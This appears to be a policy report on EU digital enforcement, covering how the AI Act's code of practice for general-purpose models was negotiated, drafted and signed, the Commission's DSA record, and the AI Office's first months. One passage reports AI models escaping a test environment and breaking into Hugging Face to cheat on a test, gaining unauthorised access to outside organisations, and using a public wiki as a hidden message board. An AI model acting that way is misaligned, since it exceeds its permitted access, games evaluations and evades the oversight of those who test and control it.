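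The code is supposed to be temporary because product-safety law relies on harmonised standards. Torchio and Goodger (2025), in *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, expected the European standards bodies to need up to three years for the standards on high-risk systems. The Commission's May 2023 request to those bodies for AI standards did not cover general-purpose models, and a code could fill that gap more quickly than new standards.

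| Feature of the AI Act's codes | Closest source |
|---|---|
| Name | Disinformation code |
| Regulator organises the drafting | DSA |
| Objectives, indicators and regular reports | DSA |
| Joint assessment by the regulator and a board | DSA |
| Helps to demonstrate compliance | GDPR |
| Counts when the regulator sets a fine | GDPR |
| General validity | GDPR |
| Gives way to a harmonised standard | Product-safety law |
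| Commission can write its own rules if the code fails | Product-safety law |

The codes therefore take most of their legal effects from the GDPR and most of their procedure from the DSA. The negotiators seem to have consulted both laws until late in the talks, since the text of 28 November did not mention general validity or an assessment by the AI Board. That text also gave signatories the presumption of conformity that the final Act reserves for standards.

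The AI Office appointed independent experts to draft the first code, which doesn't match any of the three models. Companies or their associations usually write codes under the GDPR and the DSA, and standards bodies work by consensus. Article 56 of the AI Act mentions independent experts only among those who may support the process.

### How codes entered the Act

Neither Parliament nor the Council had proposed codes of practice for general-purpose models before the trilogues. Parliament wanted binding duties for foundation models, and the Council wanted the Commission to adapt the rules for high-risk systems to general-purpose ones.

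France, Germany and Italy set out a different plan in *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023). They opposed "un-tested norms" for foundation models and dividing the models into two tiers. Instead they wanted "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Developers would have to publish a model card, a short document describing a model's capabilities, limits and safety test results. A governance body could check the cards, but sanctions could follow only after an observation period, and only if developers repeatedly broke the codes and an impact assessment supported penalties.

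The three governments named two models for their codes. One was the set of principles that the G7 group of rich countries was developing in its "Hiroshima process", and the other was Article 69 of the draft AI Act, which encouraged voluntary codes for lower-risk systems. They mentioned the GDPR and the DSA only as laws that the AI Act would complement. Taylor Wessing attributes their position to pressure from their domestic AI companies. Google had also suggested a code of practice.

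Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* reports that the three governments circulated their paper on Saturday 18 November, the day before the Commission's compromise. Kelly's report suggests that they circulated it the day after the compromise. The Commission is unlikely to have written its text overnight, but it already knew of the governments' objections because they had distanced themselves from Spain's approach in the preceding weeks. Its compromise kept the two tiers and introduced codes of practice for models with systemic risk. Taylor Wessing judged that the compromise weakened regulation overall, and reported that it became the basis for further talks.

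The compromise did not immediately end the deadlock. Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock* reported that technical negotiators made no progress on 27 November. The next day Spain told the other governments that its new text contained "only very limited obligations" and introduced codes of practice, through which providers would meet the requirements for systemic risk.

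| | Three governments' paper, 18 November | Spanish text, 28 November | Final Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties in the law | Publish a model card | Duties for all models, more for systemic risk | Duties for all models, more for systemic risk |
| Role of the code | Takes the place of most legal duties | Gives a presumption of conformity | Helps to show compliance |
| Sanctions | None at first | Commission can enforce the duties | Fines from August 2026 |

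*Statement by Commissioner Breton* (Breton, 2023) reports that the last trilogue took 37 hours. The deal kept the binding duties and the two tiers, with codes to be used until standards arrived. SCL's *European Parliament and Council reach provisional agreement on AI Act* reports that member states also gained a say in designing the codes through the AI Board.

### A lesson or the price of agreement

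Codes of practice entered the Act mainly to secure agreement. They appeared within days of the three governments' demand for self-regulation, and Spain used them to reassure governments that the legal duties would be light. Parliament's negotiators had expected such a trade. On 15 November Benifei said that leaving foundation models to a future AI body and to implementing acts might unblock the talks, but he called delegation "not the desired scenario".

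The concession to the three governments was also fairly small. They wanted codes to replace most legal duties, but the final codes only explain how to meet them. The governments also did not get their way on the two tiers or, eventually, on sanctions.

The evidence that drafters learned from earlier codes is stronger for the design of the AI Act's codes. Critics had faulted the 2018 disinformation code for its lack of enforcement, and the AI Act's codes rest on duties that the Commission can enforce with fines. Kutterer and Karathanasis think that the AI Act draws "critical lessons" from earlier codes by giving the Commission and outside groups a clearer role. The copied wording shows that the drafters worked from the DSA's article. However, no negotiating document cites experience with earlier codes as a reason for using them, and drafters in a hurry would probably have copied the nearest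 available text even if they had learned nothing from those codes.

Even if all the governments had wanted detailed requirements, legislators could not have written them in late 2023, because there were no settled methods for testing a model for dangerous capabilities. Some instrument would have had to supply the details later, and the political dispute helps to explain why legislators chose one that companies could decline to sign.

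### Writing the first code

The AI Office invited participants on 30 July 2024, two days before the AI Act entered into force, and nearly 1,000 joined. Thirteen independent chairs and vice-chairs, most of them specialists in computer science or AI governance, led four working groups and wrote the drafts. The chairs and vice-chairs did not need the participants' consent to the text.

The first draft appeared on 14 November 2024, the second on 19 December and the third on 11 March 2025. The second ran to 66 pages, up from 36 in the first. The final version came out on 10 July, more than two months after the legal deadline of 2 May and about three weeks before the duties began to apply. It has 40 measures, according to EPRS (2025), the European Parliament's research service.

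The worst dispute was over which systemic risks companies had to assess. Torchio and Goodger, who analysed the drafts for the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank, report that the first draft put six risks in one list. The second draft separated "systemic risks", such as nuclear risks and loss of human oversight, from "additional risks for consideration", which included risks to fundamental rights and public security. The third described the additional risks as risks "for potential consideration", which made them sound even more optional.

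Seven members of Parliament who had negotiated the AI Act objected in a letter, quoted in Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, that assessing risks to fundamental rights and democracy had become "suddenly entirely voluntary". They had a good textual argument, since the Act's definition of systemic risk mentions fundamental rights. The other side could point to the requirement that a systemic risk be specific to the most advanced capabilities.

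The third draft also had critics on the opposite side. A contributor to Verfassungsblog (2025) argued that it went beyond the duties in the Act and that the Commission would exceed its powers if it approved the draft unchanged.

The final code removed the labels that had caused the protests. Torchio and Goodger welcomed this as the end of the hierarchy of risks, but part of that hierarchy survives. Signatories must always treat the code's four main risks, such as weapons and loss of control, as systemic. For others, including risks to fundamental rights, they must now analyse whether the risk is systemic, document the analysis and publish a summary. Each company still decides whether the risk is systemic, at least until the AI Office challenges its conclusion.

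Other provisions also changed. The final code requires outside evaluations of new models with systemic risk, unless a model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies. It omits the whistleblower protection in earlier drafts. Torchio and Goodger object mainly that the AI Office receives a company's full risk report only when the model is released, and may therefore learn of a danger too late. They also complain that the main copyright measures cover only material that companies collect by crawling the web, although developers train models on other data too, such as data from their own platforms' users.

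Companies had better access to the drafters than other participants did. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, found that model providers had their own workshops and privileged meetings with the Commission. Article 56 partly justifies this, since it gives providers a more direct role than civil society, and only providers have to follow the code. Torchio and Goodger still saw a risk of regulatory capture, in which the regulated companies gain control of the rules. They thought the Commission had managed most of the process well but had become less transparent in the final months.

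The US government also pressed the EU over the code. After the May deadline passed, about 50 European companies, including Siemens and the French model developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the AI Act, according to CFG's *Enforcement spotlight* (2025). More than 40 experts and 52 civil society groups urged the Commission to refuse. The duties for model providers took effect on time.

### Who signed

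A day after the code was published, Meta, Google and OpenAI had not decided whether to sign, according to Agence Europe's *Following publication of code of practice on AI models, sector’s major players*. The code had 26 signatories by 1 August 2025. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) lists Amazon, Google, Microsoft, IBM and OpenAI among them, along with the German company Aleph Alpha and Mistral, which had asked for a pause only weeks before signing.

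Meta refused to sign the code. The Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek had not signed by early 2026 either, according to Wikipedia's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. All four companies publish the weights of important models, so the code's coverage is weakest for the models that are hardest to withdraw after release.

xAI, the developer of Grok, signed only the chapter on safety and security, and has to demonstrate compliance on transparency and copyright in other ways. The AI Act expressly allows a provider whose models pose no systemic risk to skip the safety part, but it does not mention the reverse. The Commission accepted xAI's partial signature all the same. This was easier because the final code consists of three separately written chapters.

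Companies that refused to sign the code, such as Meta, must still complete the most contested disclosure, the public summary of training data, because the AI Office wrote the template itself and kept it outside the code.

According to Torchio and Goodger, the AI Office also promised signatories a year of leniency from August 2025. This made little difference in practice, because the office could not fine any model provider before August 2026. Kutterer and Karathanasis had the opposite worry, that companies might not sign because they believed the regulator would first pursue signatories that broke their commitments.

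In February 2026 the AI Office set up a taskforce to help the signatories, by then 29, apply the code consistently (*GPAI Signatory Taskforce*, 2026). In July OpenAI explained how its safety practices match the code (Daws, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*, 2026). The AI Office sent model providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August.

Companies still need help interpreting parts of the code. On 28 October the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), which covers only the commitment on who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. The report distinguishes four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the management works. It finds the greatest need for clarification in the measure on dividing up these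 responsibilities, and includes a detailed checklist for that measure.

### The record of the disinformation code

The disinformation code has been in use longer than any comparable EU code, and its record is mixed. According to CFG, a report published in summer 2025 by the European Digital Media Observatory, a network of researchers and fact-checkers, found that the largest platforms had complied unevenly and only in part. Google and TikTok had stronger systems, while Meta and Microsoft lagged in transparency and in measuring the effects of their work. Twitter left the code in 2023.

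A signature is therefore weak evidence that a company does what it promised. Google and Microsoft have signed both the disinformation code and the AI code, and Microsoft was one of the two companies that lagged on disinformation. Measurement may also be a problem for the AI code. Its second draft included performance indicators, but the final version relies on commitments and measures, which makes it harder to compare what the signatories have achieved.

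The comparison has limits. The observatory assessed the code before it became part of the DSA, so its findings show how companies behave when commitments are voluntary and fines are unlikely. Since July 2025, the largest platforms' yearly independent audits have had to cover their commitments under the disinformation code, but the AI Act has no equivalent audit. On the other hand, a model developer has more control over whether it tests its own model than a platform has over what millions of people post.

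Defenders of the AI code reply that it is backed by binding law, unlike the disinformation code of 2018. A company that leaves the code still has all its legal duties, and the Commission can fine it for breaking them. Kutterer and Karathanasis add that codes can improve, as the disinformation code did in 2022. The AI Office has to encourage similar revisions, and Torchio and Goodger expect the first review by 2027.

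Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) argues that the code also benefits countries outside the EU, because they can learn from the EU's attempt even as many of them move away from strict AI regulation. The think tank interface (formerly SNV) regarded the code as the first major effort to make safety principles for advanced AI enforceable. It expected the code's success to depend on whether the EU had the will and capacity to enforce it.

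## What central enforcement has delivered so far

The Commission has moved faster in the DSA cases it has finished than the Irish data protection authority did in two of its best-known inquiries. But the Commission has hired staff more slowly than it planned, and part of its oldest DSA case is still open after almost three years. It has had enforcement powers over AI model providers only since August 2026, and by 6 December it had asked them many questions but had not announced formal proceedings. Critics worry that the Commission may be lenient with American companies because it also negotiates trade with the US government.

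### The DSA cases

The European Commission opened 19 formal proceedings under the DSA between 2023 and the end of 2025, according to its *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026). In 2026 it opened at least four more, against Snapchat, Booking.com, the online retailer Shein, and X over its chatbot Grok. The Commission's online list of its DSA actions, updated on 6 November, covers 25 platforms and three search engines, including ChatGPT, which it designated as a search engine on 31 August.

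Seven decisions have ended all or part of a case:

| Company | Result | Proceedings opened | Date of result | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | Commitments on TikTok Lite | April 2024 | 5 August 2024 | 3 |
| AliExpress | Commitments | March 2024 | 18 June 2025 | 15 |
| X | €120 million fine | December 2023 | 5 December 2025 | 24 |
| TikTok | Commitments | February 2024 | 5 December 2025 | 22 |
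| Temu | €200 million fine | October 2024 | 28 May 2026 | 19 |
| AliExpress | €550 million fine | March 2024 | 20 July 2026 | 28 |
| Meta | Commitments | April 2024 | 30 November 2026 | 31 |

*The Commission takes the lead*, by the law firm Loyens & Loeff, identifies transparency and the assessment of systemic risk as the two priorities in this record. The fine against X concerned transparency. The marketplace Temu based its risk assessment on general information about e-commerce and did not examine its own service. *AliExpress fine* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission fined AliExpress for failing to stop the sale of counterfeit, unsafe and illegal products.

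The Commission got its quickest result by threatening interim measures. In April 2024 it told TikTok that it intended to impose them on its TikTok Lite app. TikTok suspended the disputed functions within two days, and its commitments became binding in August. Under the GDPR, an authority outside Ireland would have had to wait for the Irish authority or prove exceptional urgency.

### Speed compared with the GDPR

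GDPR inquiries and DSA cases both open formally and can end in a fine, so it is fair to compare the time from opening to fine. The Commission took 19 to 28 months in its three DSA cases. The Irish authority took about 33 months to fine WhatsApp and 79 months to fine Google over location data.

Part of the difference comes from the procedure. The WhatsApp case took more than eight months after the Irish authority sent its draft to the other authorities, a stage the DSA does not have. The Commission also does some investigating before it formally opens a case. Counted from the first request for information, its cases against Temu, X and AliExpress took 23, 26 and 32 months. The Irish authority may also have investigated before opening its inquiries, so it isn't clear how much of the difference this explains.

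A bigger problem is that the comparison leaves out unfinished cases. The fine against X settled only part of the proceedings the Commission opened in December 2023. In January 2026 the Commission extended the rest to cover X's recommender systems, the algorithms that choose what users see, and this part has now lasted longer than the whole WhatsApp inquiry. The main proceedings against TikTok and Meta date from the first half of 2024. The Commission sent each company preliminary findings three times in 2026, most recently on 3 December, when it announced in *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* that Meta had failed to protect users from scam advertisements. It had fined neither company by early November. If these cases end in fines, the Commission's average will worsen.

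Central enforcement is therefore probably somewhat faster, but three fines are a small sample. It is clearer that central enforcement has removed the GDPR's worst kind of delay, the wait for a lead authority's draft decision.

### What the cases have changed

Sarah K's *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* (2026), written for the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, gives a favourable account of the Commission's work. She argues that the Commission no longer lets platforms "mark their own homework". The Commission called Meta's assessment of the risks to children under 13 "incomplete and arbitrary" because Meta had not properly considered outside evidence. It has also begun to challenge features on which platforms' business models depend, such as infinite scroll and autoplay. This is a real change of approach, but many of her examples are preliminary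 findings, which the companies can still rebut.

Even a final decision takes time to have an effect. Temu's action plan includes a risk analysis specific to its platform and a check on whether its recommender systems spread illegal goods, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026). The Commission accepted the plan in October 2026, two years after it opened the case, and Temu then had four months to produce an interim assessment. Meta also has four months to carry out its commitments, which should make it easier to report illegal content and challenge moderation decisions, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta's commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*.

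CFG cites mixed evidence on the DSA's effects. After Romania annulled its presidential election over suspected manipulation on TikTok, the Commission opened an investigation, and TikTok added 120 specialists on manipulation and improved its labelling of political content. But a NATO research centre that examined Facebook posts from Polish and Lithuanian accounts in 2023 and 2024 found no overall decline in harmful content after the DSA took effect. Those posts predate every DSA fine, so the study is better evidence of the law's early effect on companies than of the effect of enforcement.

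### Staff, money and litigation

The Commission funds its DSA supervision through a fee, so it does not face the shortage of money that data protection authorities do. But in 2025 it spent €42.6 million on this supervision, nearly €16 million less than forecast, partly because it recruited 80 people later than planned. Over the year it had the equivalent of about 138 full-time staff on this work, two-thirds of them contract agents, and they sent more than 80 requests for information.

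The fee has also led to a lot of litigation. In March 2026 the European Commission counted eleven pending court cases, brought by the companies behind Facebook, TikTok, Google's services, Amazon, Zalando and the pornography site Stripchat. Two of them concern the 2023 fees. The General Court ruled on those fees in September 2025, and its rulings are now under appeal. All the companies nevertheless paid their 2025 fees on time, a total of €54.8 million.

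Fines may be harder to collect, and the EU courts can also be slow. *Closing the EU Enforcement Gap* (Zenner and Koomen, 2026) cites the Google Shopping competition case, in which more than seven years passed between the Commission's decision and the final dismissal of Google's appeal. According to the paper, the conduct continued throughout. Moving cases away from Ireland avoids the Irish courts, but companies with large legal budgets can still keep a case going for years.

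### The AI Office's first four months

The Commission's powers over model providers began on 2 August 2026. A few days earlier, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the unit responsible for evaluating models had 36 people. By late September the AI safety unit had about 40, according to a New York Times article cited in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). The two figures probably describe the same unit, and the AI Office as a whole is larger. The office appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as its lead scientific adviser, according to *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (European Commission, 2026).

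The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. The date of 29 August, which also circulates, must be wrong, because by 26 August Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, had told Euractiv that the Commission had used its new powers that week.

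Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* describes two sets of questions the EU sent to AI companies. Some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they protect the models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright, including companies that had not published the required summary of their training data. Virkkunen said the office had not written to every provider about safety because it was already in close contact with some of them.

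Those contacts probably included OpenAI and Anthropic. In July two OpenAI models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on the test. An Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. In September OpenAI confirmed that its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, had used an Austrian wiki as a message board.

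Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, reports that OpenAI filed an incident report on the wiki. The AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay". Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, would not say when the report had arrived. OpenAI's leaders had reportedly known of the incident for weeks before confirming it publicly. On 11 September Regnier said it was "high time" for providers to get their models under control and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases.

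The Commission then formally questioned both companies about the incidents, as dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported on 9 October. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, says the AI Office had found the documents the companies provided voluntarily insufficient. In November, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), the Commission followed up by asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

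On 6 December the Commission was still assessing the replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open as early as that month.

The Commission may have trouble showing that the Act applies. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, notes that lawyers dispute the Act's reach, and according to the New York Times article, it generally exempts testing before a model's release. OpenAI could argue that this exemption covers a test in its own laboratory. The argument is weaker for any model that was already on sale in the EU at the time, but the Commission has declined to say which versions are available there. Exempting such tests would be odd, because the Act treats loss of control as a systemic risk and the most serious incidents so far happened during tests.

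Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament and an ally of Commission President Ursula von der Leyen, said that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like. In an open letter, The Future Society and other groups urged the EU to follow its requests for information with model evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also wanted it to build the capacity to check what companies report, such as how much computing power they use. The second demand seems more urgent, because an office that cannot check a company's answers has to rely on the company it is investigating.

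The complaint about slowness is less convincing. The DSA's duties for the largest platforms began to apply in August 2023, and the Commission opened its first proceedings in mid-December. An AI case opened in December 2026 would follow almost the same timetable.

The Commission's enforcement teams do not yet work together as closely as supporters of central enforcement hoped. Zenner and Koomen say that the AI Office has struggled to coordinate with the DSA and DMA teams on shared problems such as deepfakes. The DSA team now oversees ChatGPT as a search engine, while the AI Office oversees its underlying models. Lena-Maria Böswald of the think tank interface recommends, in an analysis summarised by Uuk, that the teams connect their risk assessments and develop a shared method for rating risks.

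### Trade pressure and independence

The Commission both enforces the EU's digital laws and negotiates its trade agreements, whereas the national authorities that enforce the GDPR do not handle trade policy. A foreign government that dislikes a fine from the Commission can therefore threaten tariffs, and the Commission can end the threat by delaying the fine.

According to CFG, American negotiators called the DSA and the DMA "non-tariff barriers" during the 2025 trade talks. Zenner and Koomen write that the Commission delayed DMA decisions against Apple and Meta that year after tariff threats. They also say that in early 2026 von der Leyen personally directed the delay of a fine over Google Search that the competition department had already prepared. More than 30 civil society organisations called this a capitulation to US pressure.

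Some patterns in the DSA record fit this account. The Commission imposed €750 million of its €870 million in fines on Chinese-linked marketplaces. It took almost 17 months to move from preliminary findings to a fine for X, compared with 10 months for Temu and 13 for AliExpress. It sent Google, Apple, Amazon and Microsoft repeated requests for information but had opened no DSA proceedings against any of them by early November 2026.

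Each of these patterns also has an innocent explanation. It may be easier to prove that a marketplace sells unsafe toys than that a social network harms public debate. The decision against X was the first of its kind, so the Commission had reason to take extra care in preparing it. Google and the others may comply better, or their cases may be less urgent.

The Commission has also taken enforcement action against American companies. In 2025 it fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million under the DMA. It fined X in December of that year and opened a further case over Grok seven weeks later. In 2026 it designated ChatGPT and questioned OpenAI and Anthropic, while President Trump was dismissing the existential risks of AI as a "hoax".

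The Commission has replied publicly that its digital rules are not up for negotiation, a claim the US government disputed. In autumn 2026 Virkkunen promised to keep enforcing the AI Act and said the Commission stood ready "to take all necessary steps". The Commission had earlier argued that the EU treaties already guarantee its independence, but the treaties do not stop commissioners from considering the EU's own trade interests when they decide a case.

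On balance, the evidence shows that trade pressure can affect when the Commission acts, at least under the DMA and competition law, but not that it has stopped a DSA or AI Act case. Zenner and Koomen suggest that the Commission may hold back to avoid a dispute. This would be the most worrying effect and the hardest to detect, because outsiders cannot count the cases the Commission decides not to open.

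Pressure comes from industry as well as foreign governments. Zenner and Koomen report that the digital industry's spending on lobbying in Brussels rose from €97 million in 2021 to €151 million in 2025. Politics can also speed up a case, as public anger did after the Romanian election. But a regulator that responds to public anger may act quickly in a crisis and lose interest afterwards.

### A separate enforcement agency

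On 1 September 2026, Zenner, who advised Parliament on the AI Act, and Koomen published a plan to move enforcement out of the Commission. They would turn the European Health and Digital Executive Agency (HaDEA), which manages EU funding programmes, into a Digital Enforcement Agency during the EU's next long-term budget, from 2028 to 2034.

The new body could not be an executive agency like HaDEA, because EU law limits executive agencies to managing spending programmes. Parliament and Council would have to adopt a founding law that made it a decentralised agency with powers over private companies. They would then have to amend the DSA, the DMA, the AI Act and other laws to transfer the Commission's powers to it. The plan would reuse HaDEA's premises and administrative systems, and Zenner and Koomen think this would provoke less opposition than creating an agency from scratch.

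The Commission would still decide which platforms and models are subject to the special duties. The agency would investigate companies, inspect them and impose fines. An executive board would take the final decisions, and the Commission's representative on it would have no vote. Each stage of a case would have a legal deadline, and an escalation procedure would apply if the agency missed one. The agency could also intervene in cross-border GDPR cases, but only after the Commission had formally found that national enforcement had failed.

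Zenner and Koomen estimate that the agency would need 450 to 500 people, based on ten staff for each supervised company in each field. They estimate 140 for AI models and data processing, more than three times the size of the AI Office's safety unit, though that figure includes some work under other laws. About 350 people would come from the Commission's enforcement teams. That number is based on planned posts, so the agency could take over vacancies as well as cases from the Commission. The agency would receive the DSA fee, and providers under laws without a fee, such as the AI Act, could have to start paying one.

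The main benefit would be protection from trade threats. A foreign government would gain less by threatening the Commission if the Commission could not stop a fine. But that government could still press the Commission not to designate a company, or press legislators to weaken the law or cut the agency's budget. Designation is the most political decision, and keeping it in the Commission leaves it with the body under the most pressure.

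EU law also limits the powers an agency can have. Since the *Meroni* judgment of 1958, the EU's Court of Justice has allowed agencies only clearly defined powers, without the wide discretion that amounts to making policy. The Court relaxed this in 2014, when it let the EU's financial markets authority restrict short selling under precise conditions. Zenner and Koomen think their agency would meet the test if the law defined its powers narrowly and courts could review every decision. That seems achievable for a missing advertising archive or an unpublished summary of training data. It is harder for systemic risk, because the enforcer has to judge whether a company has done enough to protect elections or prevent loss of control over AI, and neither the DSA nor the AI Act sets precise conditions for that judgment.

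Other proposals make the trade-off differently. Ryan, who had counted the Irish authority's unresolved cases, has joined colleagues in calling for a taskforce of senior Commission officials. This would need no new law but would leave enforcement under political control. CERRE, a think tank, has proposed a European Digital Agency that could take over the Commission's powers under the DSA, the DMA and the AI Act's rules for models. Its members include several companies that such an agency would supervise. Zenner and Koomen suggest beginning with a forum where existing regulators share information, and they think it could start work in 2027.

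They expect resistance from the Commission, national authorities that would lose cases, companies that benefit from the present arrangement, and governments that want to limit EU spending. Moving several hundred investigators could also disrupt ongoing cases.

The Irish authority has been slow despite its independence, so independence would not make the agency fast. The deadlines and staffing in Zenner and Koomen's plan address delay more directly, and legislators could give both to the Commission without creating an agency.
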